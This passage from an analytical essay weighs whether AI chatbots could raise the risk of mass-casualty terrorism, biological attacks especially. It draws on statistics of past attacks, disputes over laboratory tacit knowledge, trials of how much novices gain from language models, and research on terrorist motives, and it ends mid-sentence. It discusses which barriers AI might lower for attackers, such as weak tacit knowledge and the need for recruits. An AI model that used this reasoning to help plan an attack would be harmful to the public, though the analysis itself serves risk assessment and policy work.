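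Abandoned plans, by contrast, cause the record to understate the number of failures. Mueller and Stewart left out people who were deterred, or whom the authorities stopped too early to charge with terrorism. *Missing data as data* (2022) uses burglary to explain why such gaps matter. If 99 per cent of a city's residents report no burglaries, there are probably very few, but the same report from only 10 per cent is much weaker evidence. A successful mass-casualty attack almost always becomes public, while a plan dropped after a week almost never does. The true success rate per plan is therefore lower than the record suggests, which favours the incompetence argument, at least for the past. But some people will have given up because they correctly judged the task to be beyond them, and a better tool might encourage them to try again.

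### A few attacks do much of the harm

Even a fair sample of attackers would consist mostly of ordinary ones. Paul Pillar, who spent nearly 30 years in the CIA, told Mother Jones that terrorists, like everyone else, range from dumb to very smart, and that a couple of recent failures were a poor basis for inferring a trend. He added that terrorist groups take a chance on volunteers, who often supply most of the initiative, rather than choosing the best applicants for a fixed number of places. The magazine contrasted attempts by such volunteers with operations that a group plans meticulously and staffs with its best people. The failures of 2009 and 2010 were mostly attempts by volunteers, so they showed little about whether al-Qaeda could still carry out a meticulously planned operation.

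The distinction matters because deaths from terrorism are distributed very unequally across attacks. Pacific Standard's *The Physics of Terror* explains that one would expect thousands of attacks that kill a handful of people or nobody, a few hundred that kill a dozen, a few dozen that kill a hundred, and a handful on the scale of 9/11. Such a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict. An average death toll calculated from a period without such an event can therefore be far too low.

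In *Terrorism and Counterterrorism Since 9/11* (2012), Mueller and Stewart wrote that 9/11 was increasingly standing out as "an aberration, not a harbinger". Clauset and Woodard tested a version of that claim in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2013) by estimating how likely an attack of that size was, given all the smaller ones.

They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. In the simplest form of their model, the probability that an attack kills *x* people, for *x* of ten or more, is proportional to *x*^(−2.4). Under this rule, called a power law, attacks that kill at least 100 people are about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least ten, and attacks that kill at least 1,000 are another 25 times rarer. Among attacks that kill at least ten people, the deadliest tenth would account for about half of the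 deaths. Each attack in this group has about a 1 in 2,600 chance of killing at least 2,749 people, the reported toll in New York on 9/11. The database contains 994 attacks that killed ten or more, so the chance that at least one of them would be as large as 9/11 is about 32 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the exponent is exactly 2.4 and that a power law is the right curve. To allow for error in both, Clauset and Woodard removed 9/11 from the data and drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining attacks. They fitted a curve to the large attacks in each sample, calculated the chance of at least one event of 2,749 deaths or more, and averaged the results. They repeated this with two other curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, under which very large attacks are rarer.

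| Curve fitted to large attacks | Chance of at least one 9/11-sized attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, from ten deaths upward | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point estimated from the data | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

The data could not show which curve was right, so the paper reported the whole range, 11 to 35 per cent. A second database gave 53 per cent, with an interval from 12 to 85. There were too few large attacks for a precise estimate, but none of the main estimates is close to zero. Although an attack as large as 9/11 was unlikely in any given year, it was not very surprising over 40 years.

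Clauset and Woodard also made a forecast for 2012 to 2021, which depended heavily on the number of attacks. If about 2,000 deadly attacks a year continued, the chance of another attack as large as 9/11 was 19 to 46 per cent. At 400 a year, it was 4 to 12 per cent.

The study provides little evidence about engineered diseases. Chemical and biological attacks had only about a 2 per cent chance of producing an event that large, with an interval from zero to 8.5 per cent, because such attacks were rare at every size. The database also includes only attacks that killed somebody, so the study does not measure how often attackers fail or contradict the claim that most of them are incompetent. It does undermine the argument that total deaths will be low because the typical attacker is incompetent. Suppose that 100 attempts in a row have failed, which puts the upper bound on the success rate at 3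 per cent. If a success would kill 3,000 people, an average of up to 90 deaths per attempt is still consistent with that record.

### Whether conditions stay the same

All of these calculations assume that future attempts will resemble past ones. Clauset and Woodard acknowledge that their method assumes the process that produces attacks does not change. They think this is unlikely to hold in the long term, because technology, population, culture and politics all change. A published comment on their paper, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), illustrates the problem with presidential assassinations. A forecaster in 1864 who relied only on history would have expected no American president to be killed in office over the next 40 years, but assassins killed three.

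Researchers who study war face the same difficulty, even though their record is much longer. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) notes that scholars have reached opposite conclusions about whether war is declining, depending on which conflicts they choose, what they measure and how they define change. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, cites Cirillo and Taleb's finding that the gaps between armed conflicts are so long that a few decades of relative peace are not statistically significant.

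Defenders of the incompetence argument can reply that the record of terrorism is still evidence. It covers sects, jihadist networks and lone actors, both rich and poor, in many countries over several decades. If such different people kept failing, the cause is probably something they had in common, such as the difficulty of the task. Parts of the pattern have also been stable. The number of deadly attacks a year rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the share that killed ten or more people stayed at around 8 per cent.

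Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) give this reply a mathematical form in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. They argue that the rule of three ignores what people usually know before the count begins. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent, a substance used in medical scans, and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the risk at 1.8 per cent. But if doctors know that an older agent causes reactions in 0.15 per cent of patients, and have reason to expect the new one to be similar, the bound falls to 0.11 per cent. Likewise, someone with independent grounds for thinking that mass-casualty weapons are very hard to make can draw a stronger conclusion from 20 failures than the rule of three permits.

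An invented example shows how much a record of failures should lower the estimated chance of success. Suppose someone initially thinks the success rate is equally likely to be 1, 5 or 20 per cent. The chance that the next attempt succeeds is then the average of the three, nearly 9 per cent. Twenty straight failures almost rule out the highest rate and lower the chance to 2.4 per cent. A hundred lower it to 1.1 per cent. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent. The Islamic State's dozens of chlorine attacks came from one organisation, so they are much weaker evidence than dozens of attempts by separate groups would be.

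Now suppose the same person thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a new tool has made the old record irrelevant. If it has, the estimate goes back to nearly 9 per cent. The overall chance that the next attempt succeeds is then about 4 per cent after 20 failures and 3 per cent after 100. The extra 80 failures lower it by only about one percentage point, because most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that conditions have changed.

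## Why attackers fail

Whether a new tool makes the record of past attacks irrelevant depends on why past attackers failed. "Incompetence" covers several causes. Some plotters lacked practical skill, some could not run a group and keep it secret, some were too impatient or frightened to follow their own plans, and some could not prepare because the police were watching them. Easily available advice would ease only some of these problems.

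### Practical skill

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. For example, someone who has read every book on swimming may still be unable to swim.

Michael Kenney, a political scientist, spent five months in Britain and Spain interviewing Islamist militants, including former Guantánamo Bay detainees, and dozens of police and intelligence officials. *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy*, published by the National Institute of Justice in 2010, uses two Greek words to distinguish the kinds of knowledge militants need. *Techne* is abstract technical knowledge, which is the same everywhere and which a manual or an instructor can teach in steps. *Métis* is practical knowledge, which people develop by doing the thing itself and which differs from place to place. Militants could get techne from documents or training camps, but they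 were often short of métis. Even those who had fought in Afghanistan or Bosnia had learned guerrilla warfare, which was little help in a secret operation in a Western city.

Al-Qaeda originally meant Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar to be pilots in the 9/11 attacks. Both were veteran fighters, but they needed help even to rent an apartment in California, and they failed to learn English or finish pilot training. The men who replaced them, including Mohamed Atta, had lived in Germany for years and already knew how to get by in the West. Similarly, the men who bombed London in 2005 had grown up in Britain. Kenney calls them petty criminals and notes that they had bomb-making skills that the doctors behind the failed car bombings of 2007 lacked.

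Kenney chose these cases knowing how they had turned out, so they illustrate the idea better than they test it. The article draws on a longer study, *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008), whose executive summary is reproduced in Schneier's *How Smart are Islamic Terrorists?*. According to that summary, even 9/11 and the Madrid and London bombings contained basic errors, and the attackers were "surprisingly careless". If successful attackers also make elementary mistakes, finding a mistake in a failed plot does not establish that it caused the failure.

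Kenney (2010) argued in *Beyond the Internet* against the common view that militants could train online without camps or practical experience. But the internet of the time mostly offered them documents, whereas a chatbot answers follow-up questions about the user's own situation. Some of the métis (practical know-how) that al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar lacked, such as enough English to deal with a landlord, is now available to anyone with a phone, but manual skill and the ability to notice when something looks wrong still take practice.

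Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University has made a similar argument about biological weapons, first in the book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which draws on oral histories of the cold-war programmes, and more recently in an article about AI. The article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, relies mainly on a Soviet attempt to move production of an anthrax weapon from the Russian institute that had designed it to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant received samples and extensive written instructions, but its staff could not make the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three more years of experiments. The whole transfer took five years, although the people involved were professionals backed by a state.

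Attackers fail partly because an expert may do something essential to an experiment without noticing it, and so cannot put it in the instructions. A colleague who works alongside the expert for long enough picks it up, often without either of them realising.

Other writers divide tacit knowledge into three kinds, which Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, summarise:

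- Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could write down, or has written down somewhere obscure, but that usually stays in people's heads.
- Somatic, or bodily, tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other physical experience.
- Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a team whose members coordinate their expertise. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that it exceeds the sum of what the members know, and that it tends to vanish when the team breaks up.

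Language models most directly help attackers overcome a lack of weak tacit knowledge, because they have absorbed a great deal of obscure text and can apply a rule of thumb to the user's case. Bodily skill still takes practice, though learners may need less of it if they get good advice about what they are doing wrong. Communal knowledge is the hardest kind for a lone actor to replace, but it is an obstacle only if the task needs a team.

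Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that beginners could use even the advice a model can give. People who need the help cannot tell when it is wrong, a problem that *Bio hazards* (2026), an article in The Economist, calls the "fundamental paradox of uplift". This problem is serious when the model is unreliable, but it matters less as the model improves, because advice that is nearly always right does not need checking. Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that correct instructions would still have to be adapted to local equipment, supplies and conditions, and that somebody with no relevant experience would not know how.

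### Organising in secret

A plotter who lacks a skill can recruit somebody who has it, but recruits have to be managed, and managing them creates evidence. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro argues in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* that terrorist groups have faced a conflict between leaders' desire to control their members and their need for secrecy since the 1880s. He draws on more than a hundred terrorist autobiographies and a cache of internal documents from al-Qaeda in Iraq.

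In "The Business Habits of Highly Effective Terrorists", a shorter account for *Foreign Affairs*, Shapiro (2013) reports that members of Italy's Red Brigades remembered spending more time accounting for their activities than training or preparing attacks. Al-Qaeda in Iraq kept spreadsheets of salary payments to hundreds of fighters. In the 1990s al-Qaeda's military commander quarrelled with an explosives expert who, among other things, had not handed in the receipts from a family trip.

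Shapiro gives two reasons why groups keep such dangerous records. The first is that large plots and long campaigns need more coordination than leaders can keep in their heads. The second is that leaders cannot trust their own members. Groups have to recruit people inclined to violence, who tend to be young men who dislike authority and want immediate recognition. Leaders cannot rely on courts or formal dismissal procedures to control them, as a company can. Leaders also need to keep violence at a particular level, since too much can drive away supporters. In 2006 the people of Anbar province turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq, partly because it attacked civilians who disagreed with it. So leaders demand reports, which create calls, emails and expense claims that intelligence agencies can find.

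Secrecy also makes it harder to learn. According to Kenney's summary, many conspiracies are divided into compartments so that a member who is caught can betray little, but this also keeps what one part of the group discovers from reaching the others. In groups without compartments, the people who prepare the attack also carry it out, and their experience often dies with them. Ouagrham-Gormley finds a similar problem in covert weapons programmes, which usually start with little relevant expertise and then work in ways that avoid detection but hinder learning. When an experiment fails, a plotter risks exposure by asking a colleague or whoever developed the method for help, as a legitimate scientist could.

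In the 2013 article, Shapiro concluded that these limits would hold and that terrorist organisations would never be more than a "tolerable nuisance" as long as intelligence and police agencies stayed vigilant. The following year the Islamic State, the successor to the group with the salary spreadsheets, captured much of Syria and Iraq. This contradicts his forecast but fits his explanation fairly well, because a group that governs territory can keep records and hold meetings without hiding from the police. It also suggests that the organisational limits apply only to groups weak enough to need secrecy.

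Working alone takes less preparation than working in a group, but one person has fewer skills and resources. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of 476 terrorist incidents in the United States in which cells and groups carried out three times as many preparatory acts as lone actors did. In another study it cites, attacks by lone actors killed an average of 0.62 people, compared with about 1.60 for attacks by groups, although lone actors in the United States were considerably more lethal, perhaps because guns are easier to get there.

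An AI adviser might change this trade-off. A plotter who can get expert answers from a chatbot has less need for recruits, and so less need to communicate with people who might reveal the plot, though a chatbot won't make unruly recruits obey orders. The plotter would gain most where they would otherwise have recruited someone for their knowledge. The trade-off remains for plots that need several people working at once, or money and premises.

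### Impatience, fear and carelessness

Some failures have little to do with skill or organisation. Pollard (2017) describes recent lone attackers who had planned and prepared for weeks or months, then suffered a loss or humiliation and attacked on impulse. Their attacks left out much of what they had prepared, so they had apparently acquired more capability than they used.

Even people who keep to a plan do so under strain. Researchers at CREST, a British centre that studies security threats, analysed more than 80 terrorist autobiographies, which described planning that took from a few minutes to six months. Many of the writers remembered tension, frayed nerves, doubt and paranoia while they prepared, and shaking hands or sleeplessness around the attack itself. Those who had got away with small crimes grew more relaxed with experience. The sample probably understates how many people lose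 their nerve and stop, because those who write autobiographies mostly survived and stayed involved long enough to have a story.

Schuurman and colleagues studied how carefully lone actors prepare by coding 198 variables for 55 people in Europe and North America between 1986 and 2015. Most were poor at keeping their plans secret and revealed their motives or capabilities in many ways, often months or years before they acted. Most also had social ties that helped sustain their motivation and their ability to attack, so "lone" describes them poorly. The researchers describe Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, and Ted Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber", as exceptional in both their isolation and their capabilities.

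The selection of cases probably exaggerates how careless attackers are. Schuurman and colleagues started from a list of 119 lone actors and kept those about whom most was known before the attack, then added 12 others whose cases were also detailed enough. Someone who confided in nobody and left few traces would be less likely to be included. One researcher coded all the cases, with no formal check on whether another would have coded them the same way.

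Carelessness may also come from belief. Kenney's informants suggested that some militants took few precautions because they were convinced that God had already decided their fate. Better information would not make such people careful or make impulsive people patient. But a tool that shortened months of preparation to days might let an impulsive attacker have more of the plan ready. This is speculative, but if it is right, impulsiveness protects people partly because preparation is slow.

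### Police pressure and lost havens

Outside pressure sometimes stops plots that might otherwise have worked. Schuurman and colleagues cite a finding that the police or the public first discovered more than 80 per cent of the foiled attacks on American targets between 1999 and 2009. That figure covers only foiled attacks, so it does not measure the chance of catching a plot.

Pressure from the authorities also makes attackers less skilled. Militants can acquire métis only by practising, and practice attracts attention. Once the Afghan camps where Atta had trained were gone, his successors had to practise where the police could see them. Kenney describes how police and intelligence agencies in Spain and Britain began intercepting more communications and making more arrests after the Madrid and London bombings. Some groups cut live practice to a minimum to stay hidden, but they learned less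 and made mistakes that alert officers could detect.

Ouagrham-Gormley argues from the histories of Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo that an expected inspection or police visit can damage a weapons programme even if it finds nothing, because people stop work, move equipment and sometimes destroy their own documents and stocks. Ouagrham-Gormley therefore recommends adding on-site inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, and helping more countries to control exports. Export controls force a secret programme to combine mismatched equipment from different sources, which creates technical problems that its staff may be unable to solve.

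Information cannot give attackers back a lost safe haven or hide their physical work. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, points out that buying equipment and experimenting leave traces that existing controls are designed to detect, and that generative AI does not remove these constraints. But AI does change the earliest stage of a plot, because a person who once had to consult specialist literature or approach people with laboratory experience can now ask a chatbot. Unless chatbot companies notice these questions, the authorities may lose some early warnings, though they would keep the later ones.

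### The dispute over laboratory skill

The argument about tacit knowledge became sharper in 2026, as AI models began to do well on written tests of laboratory problem-solving. If inexperience at the bench is a strong barrier, high scores on these tests are little evidence of danger. SecureBio, a Massachusetts non-profit that designs such tests, argued in an October essay that the barrier is weak. In it, Jia and colleagues object that "tacit knowledge" is used for everything from handling basic equipment to the deepest expert intuition, and that lumping these together makes the whole look harder than it is. They arrange the skills by how long each takes to learn.

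| Kind of skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a set procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

The essay accepts that the skills at the bottom of the table are real barriers, since learning them usually takes years of practice and a mentor. But it argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational skills, which are widespread. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Some 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition in engineering living things, and amateurs work in community laboratories or at home. Training material is easy to find, and many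 procedures tolerate a fair amount of error.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND essay, Brent and McKelvey (2025) also warn that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. One of their cases is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. His case shows that such people can exist but not how common they are, and Schuurman and colleagues single him out as atypical.

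Practitioners tend to be more reassuring. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, who described biology as an apprenticeship, closer to plumbing or surgery than to other sciences. *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera's article, explains that students watch somebody else, try, fail many times and gradually develop a feel for materials and for the quirks of a particular laboratory. Each step may be simple in concept, but it requires dozens of small judgements, and errors in one step affect the next. People working alone would often be unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. Their work would fail, and they might take weeks to find out why, if they ever did. A reader with laboratory experience commented on the article that this was a slight exaggeration, and that basic coordination and first-year university knowledge are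 enough for most such work.

The two sides rely on evidence about different people. SecureBio's figures describe students and hobbyists who learn openly, usually with teachers, working equipment and a harmless goal. They show that many people can learn basic skills, but not whether those skills are enough to cause a catastrophe. Ouagrham-Gormley's histories describe states trying to produce reliable weapons in quantity, which is harder than what a lone attacker might attempt, though states had far more help. Olvera's practitioners know how often legitimate research goes wrong. None of this evidence comes from untrained people attempting the real task in secret, and nobody can lawfully run that experiment. *Bio hazards* notes that making weapon components to measure uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention.

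Ouagrham-Gormley and SecureBio disagree less about the skills themselves than their titles suggest. Ouagrham-Gormley says that a written procedure always needs adapting to the place where it is used, and SecureBio's scale puts adaptation at months to years. They disagree about whether an attacker could do without it, and about where the task ends. SecureBio's essay is about producing a pathogen in a laboratory, while Ouagrham-Gormley counts every later stage up to delivery, each of which needs different expertise. Someone might therefore produce a pathogen and still fail at a later stage.

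Expert estimates of how many Americans could misuse the genetic material of viruses differ widely. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* reports two rough estimates. In one, Matt Sharkey of RAND started with about 100,000 academics and doctoral students in the life sciences, then narrowed them to 20,000 to 30,000 after allowing for skills and equipment. Sharkey thought only about a third of these would work out an approach from published sources on their own, leaving 6,000 to 10,000. Including the private sector could raise that figure by half or even triple it.

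Michael Montague, a biosecurity specialist, started with a larger group of 400,000 to 700,000, including technicians and people in industry, and made three cuts. One in ten would have a particular kind of specialist know-how, one in ten laboratories would have the right equipment, and one person in a hundred could work unsupervised for long enough without anyone noticing. At the lower end,

400,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 40,

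and at the upper end the answer is 70. Sharkey's figure for academia alone is therefore about 90 to 250 times as large as Montague's. Much of the gap comes from the last cut, which is about secrecy. Without it, Montague's answer would be 4,000 to 7,000, close to Sharkey's.

These estimates also show roughly how much difference information could make. An adviser that explained the approach to everyone in Sharkey's group would add back the two-thirds who could not have worked it out alone, roughly tripling the total. In Montague's calculation, perfect instruction in the specialist know-how would multiply the total by at most ten, to between 400 and 700, and by less if part of that know-how is physical skill. Neither change would give anyone unsupervised access to a laboratory. Both men counted people who already had scientific training or worked in the field, so their figures don't cover complete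 beginners.

In a 2025 trial by the research group Active Site, novices with LLMs did not do significantly better at laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. Many readers took this to confirm the importance of tacit knowledge. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, looked at one task that began with planning on a computer and ended with work at the bench. The original analysis credited 56 participants in the LLM group with a correct plan. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) finished the task, so most seemed to have failed at the bench work.

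The participants' notebooks are evidence against that reading. Of the 60 who requested materials, 31 had used the wrong materials or the wrong method in their last attempt. The other 29 had an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. The models had frequently given wrong advice, and the novices had followed it. Rodriguez and colleagues say that the success rate at the bench "could be as high as" 41 per cent, because the other 31 might have been less skilled at lab work and failed more often even with a sound plan.

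Both sides can use this result. The novices failed to recognise bad advice, as Ouagrham-Gormley would expect, and 17 of the 29 with a workable approach still failed in the lab. But bad advice is a fault in the tool. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, so that part of the barrier was already shrinking when the reanalysis appeared.

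The need for hands-on skill may remain a barrier for longer. Companies and well-funded laboratories already use automated systems that reproduce some of an experienced scientist's small judgements, but experts have to recalibrate them for each new kind of work, so a novice could not simply start using one. Even the most sceptical of Olvera's interviewees expected that general-purpose laboratory robots, guided by AI trained on thousands of experiments, would eventually make such expertise transferable.

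## Is harm limited by ability or by desire?

Better advice and automated laboratories should make catastrophic attacks more common if ability is what limits them, but should barely change the harm if the limit is that hardly anybody wants to commit one.

It is hard to tell from completed attacks alone whether ability or desire limits harm. Suppose that in one country 1,000 people want to cause a catastrophe and five of them could, while in another only ten people want to and five of them could. Each country has five dangerous people, so the two would probably suffer about the same number of attacks. If a new tool then made everyone able, the first country would have 1,000 dangerous people and the second would have ten. The numbers are invented, but they show why few past attacks are compatible with very different levels of future danger. If the 995 people in the first country who want to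 cause a catastrophe but cannot were to try anyway, their failed attempts might reveal the difference sooner.

### What terrorists seem to want

Gwern infers what terrorists want from what they achieve. In a database of more than 19,000 attacks between 1968 and 2004, only 35 per cent injured anybody. But people with no organisation and hardly any preparation have killed dozens. In 1982 Woo Bum-kon, a South Korean policeman, killed at least 56 people on the spur of the moment after an argument with his girlfriend. Gwern argues that stupidity might explain one group's poor choice of methods, but not that of all groups for centuries.

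One reply is that terrorists want publicity, and that a spectacular attack brings more of it than an efficient one. Gwern doubts that this is the whole explanation, because the anthrax letters killed only five people and still caused enormous fear. Gwern's companion essay, *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, proposes that people become terrorists mainly for comradeship and status.

The idea comes largely from the political scientist Max Abrahms. In *What Terrorists Really Want* (2008), he tested the usual assumption that terrorists are rational actors pursuing political ends, and concluded that they mostly want "strong affective ties with fellow terrorists". He listed seven habits of terrorist groups that make little sense for somebody with a political goal. For example, they keep changing their platforms, reject compromises that would give them much of what they demand, and attack rivals with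 the same platform more often than their declared enemies. They also rarely obtain their strategic demands. Gwern cites a count of 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006, of which 4 per cent did so.

Studies of individual members support the social explanation. The psychologist Ariel Merari's team interviewed the families of 32 Palestinian suicide bombers and found that the bombers were ordinary in education, income and personality. Merari held the recruiting organisations mainly responsible, because their trainers worked with cells of three to six people to build a mutual commitment to die. If willingness to kill usually depends on such a group, a person alone with a chatbot may never develop it.

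In *What Makes Terrorists Tick*, Chenoweth, Miller and colleagues (2009) replied that Abrahms had overstated his case. They argued that the relationship between leaders and their supporters can explain all seven habits. For instance, a leader might reject a good compromise because accepting it would split the group.

Even if Abrahms is right about why people join, a group that offers comradeship can want to kill on a huge scale, as Aum Shinrikyo did. A group's failure to win political concessions also doesn't show that it did not want deaths. Gwern's comparison with unorganised killers is better evidence that desire limits harm, because it shows that many terrorists could kill more people than they do. Desire is therefore probably the main limit on attacks that kill dozens. The comparison is much weaker evidence about attacks that would kill thousands or millions. Very few people have the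 means for those, so the fact that people don't carry them out doesn't show that they wouldn't if they could.

### Weapons that suit few goals

The biosecurity professionals Olvera interviewed thought biological weapons were rare partly because they are bad weapons. An attacker cannot control when a contagious disease spreads or whom it infects, and would find it hard to vaccinate their own side beforehand in secret. For almost any practical goal, a conventional attack is cheaper, quicker and more predictable. AI makes some of the biological work easier, but it also makes conventional attacks and cyberattacks easier, so Olvera thinks it has not yet much changed which kind of attack people choose.

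This reasoning is about which weapons people choose, so total harm could still rise. If AI made every kind of attack easier, attackers might still prefer conventional weapons but use them more often. The reasoning also assumes that attackers have a goal that a weapon they couldn't control would undermine. Olvera accepts that the calculation could change if biological weapons became more selective, or if economic upheaval left more people angry enough to consider them.

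*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the think tank CSIS, makes a similar case about groups. Terrorist organisations tend to be conservative about weapons, because a new one that fails wastes scarce money and embarrasses them, while familiar ones work well enough. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Even the Islamic State has constituents and would not want a weapon that harmed large numbers of them.

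Supporters are an imperfect restraint, since a group can misjudge what they will accept. Al-Qaeda in Iraq made this mistake and turned the people of Anbar against it. It had time to see its support falling, but a group that released a contagious disease might not discover its mistake until it was too late to stop the disease.

### Skilled people who do not attack

American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, Transformer reports, yet the anthrax letters of 2001 remain the country's deadliest biological attack of modern times. Batalis told the magazine that people with the skills do not necessarily want to use a biological weapon. David Manheim, who founded a research organisation concerned with long-term risks, said that "most people don't want to do terrorism" and that they are busy.

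The rule of three gives a rough idea of how much this proves. At the current rate, universities would award about 250,000 such doctorates in 25 years. If none of those graduates has carried out a fatal biological attack, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share who would is about one in 83,000. The same share of the world's eight billion people would be nearly 100,000, so the scientists' restraint does not rule out a large number of willing people elsewhere. People who complete a doctorate may also be unusually unlikely to want a catastrophe.

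Not every graduate could carry out an attack. Montague estimated that 40 to 70 Americans were capable, while Sharkey thought 20,000 to 30,000 were technically capable. How much the absence of attacks proves depends on which estimate is closer to the real number.

| People able to attack | 95% upper bound on the share willing, if none has attacked |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7% |
| 70 | 4% |
| 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
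| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The absence of attacks is good evidence that very few capable people want to commit one if Sharkey is right, but hardly evidence at all if Montague is right. Even if one in every hundred scientists were willing to commit an attack, which would be an alarming rate, there would still be about a two-in-three chance that a group of 40 included none of them.

The estimated effect of a new tool also depends on which figures are used. A tool that gave another thousand people the necessary skill and access would multiply the number of capable people by at least 15 on Montague's figures, but increase it by at most 5 per cent on Sharkey's. The calculation treats the capable people as a fixed group, but correcting for turnover would not close the several-hundredfold gap between the estimates.

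### People who want mass death

At least one group, Aum Shinrikyo, is a clear exception to the view that harm is limited by a lack of desire. Its leaders wanted mass death but did less harm than they hoped because they lacked the ability.

Al-Qaeda is a harder case. Harmouch (2025) argues in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* that the group's interest in unconventional weapons has outlived Osama bin Laden, who called acquiring them a religious duty. In 2022 the group published a book by a dead commander, Abu Muhammad al-Masri, who wrote that jihadists must strive to possess such weapons. Saif al-Adel, its de facto leader, discussed them in his own book in 2023. In June 2025 a senior member of its Yemeni branch repeated a promise of attacks larger than 9/11.

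Harmouch thinks al-Qaeda has had the ambition and even the technical capability. She credits American and allied pressure with holding the group back, and quotes Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, who gives most of the credit to the CIA and the National Security Agency. Morell has an obvious interest in thinking so, but al-Qaeda did lose its Afghan camps and had specialists killed or captured. If Harmouch and Morell are right, the limit was still capability in the broad sense, which includes secrecy and somewhere to work, but technical advice does not supply those.

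Al-Qaeda's statements are also weaker evidence of desire than they appear. Al-Adel wrote that whether the group used the weapons would depend on what its enemies did, so he was describing a deterrent. Harmouch herself says that such weapons serve the group mainly as psychological and political tools. Al-Qaeda budgeted $2,000 to $4,000 for the chemical and biological programme it started in 1999, at most a hundredth of what it spent on the 9/11 attacks. Its leaders evidently wanted the weapons, but much less than they wanted other things at the time.

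CSIS sees a bigger danger in cults and individuals who want mass death for its own sake and have no supporters to protect. The FBI has begun to use the term "nihilistic violent extremists" for people who commit crimes because they hate society and want it to collapse. Zacharias Pieri of the University of South Florida told PolitiFact that such extremists do not necessarily have a clear objective and are "gamifying violence in real life".

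In November 2026 the FBI's deputy director told Congress that the bureau had more than 1,474 such cases pending, and that cases had risen by about 85 per cent during the year, according to the news agency report *US* (IANS, 2026). There are far fewer attacks than investigations. Some of the cases concern online networks that befriend children and then blackmail them into harming themselves. The FBI cautions that some members of these networks act for sexual gratification, status or belonging, so the number of cases is a poor measure of how many people want a catastrophe.

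Analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, argue in Just Security's *Setting the Record Straight on Nihilistic Violence* that the label is flawed because the official definition requires a political, social or religious goal, which truly nihilistic attackers do not have. The FBI also described the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in California as nihilistic, although the bomber followed a doctrine that rejects human procreation. Using their own, narrower definition, the analysts counted at least eight incidents of mass violence in the United States in 2024. Those incidents killed twice as many people as attacks by ideological extremists.

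The clinic bombing suggests that nihilists are not the only people with no constituency, since a doctrine hostile to human life can also leave its followers with nobody to protect. The analysts' account of motives also complicates Gwern's argument. They find that nihilistic attackers often want notoriety or acceptance in online communities, some of which glorify mass killers. Members of an ordinary terrorist group can enjoy comradeship even if their attacks kill nobody, but in a community that admires killers, the wish to belong can be a reason to kill more people.

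Even so, the analysts' examples are mostly school shootings and stabbings. Someone who wants to kill classmates and become famous for it may not want to kill a million strangers. No one knows how many would go that far, and counts of cases or even of attacks do not measure it.

### Whether intent grows with ability

People seldom plan what they believe is impossible. Someone might like the idea of society collapsing but do nothing about it for years because there is nothing they could do. Learning that an attack was feasible might turn that wish into an intent. The two explanations, as stated so far, leave this out because they treat the number of people who want a catastrophe as fixed.

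Al-Qaeda planned to make biological weapons after coming to believe that they were easy to make. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later its leader, wrote to a colleague that they had become aware of these weapons only because their enemies kept saying how simple they were to make. The weapons programme began the next month. Al-Zawahiri already wanted to kill Americans, so this belief affected his choice of means more than his basic aim.

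A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that a person attempts an attack only if

*p* × *V* > *C*,

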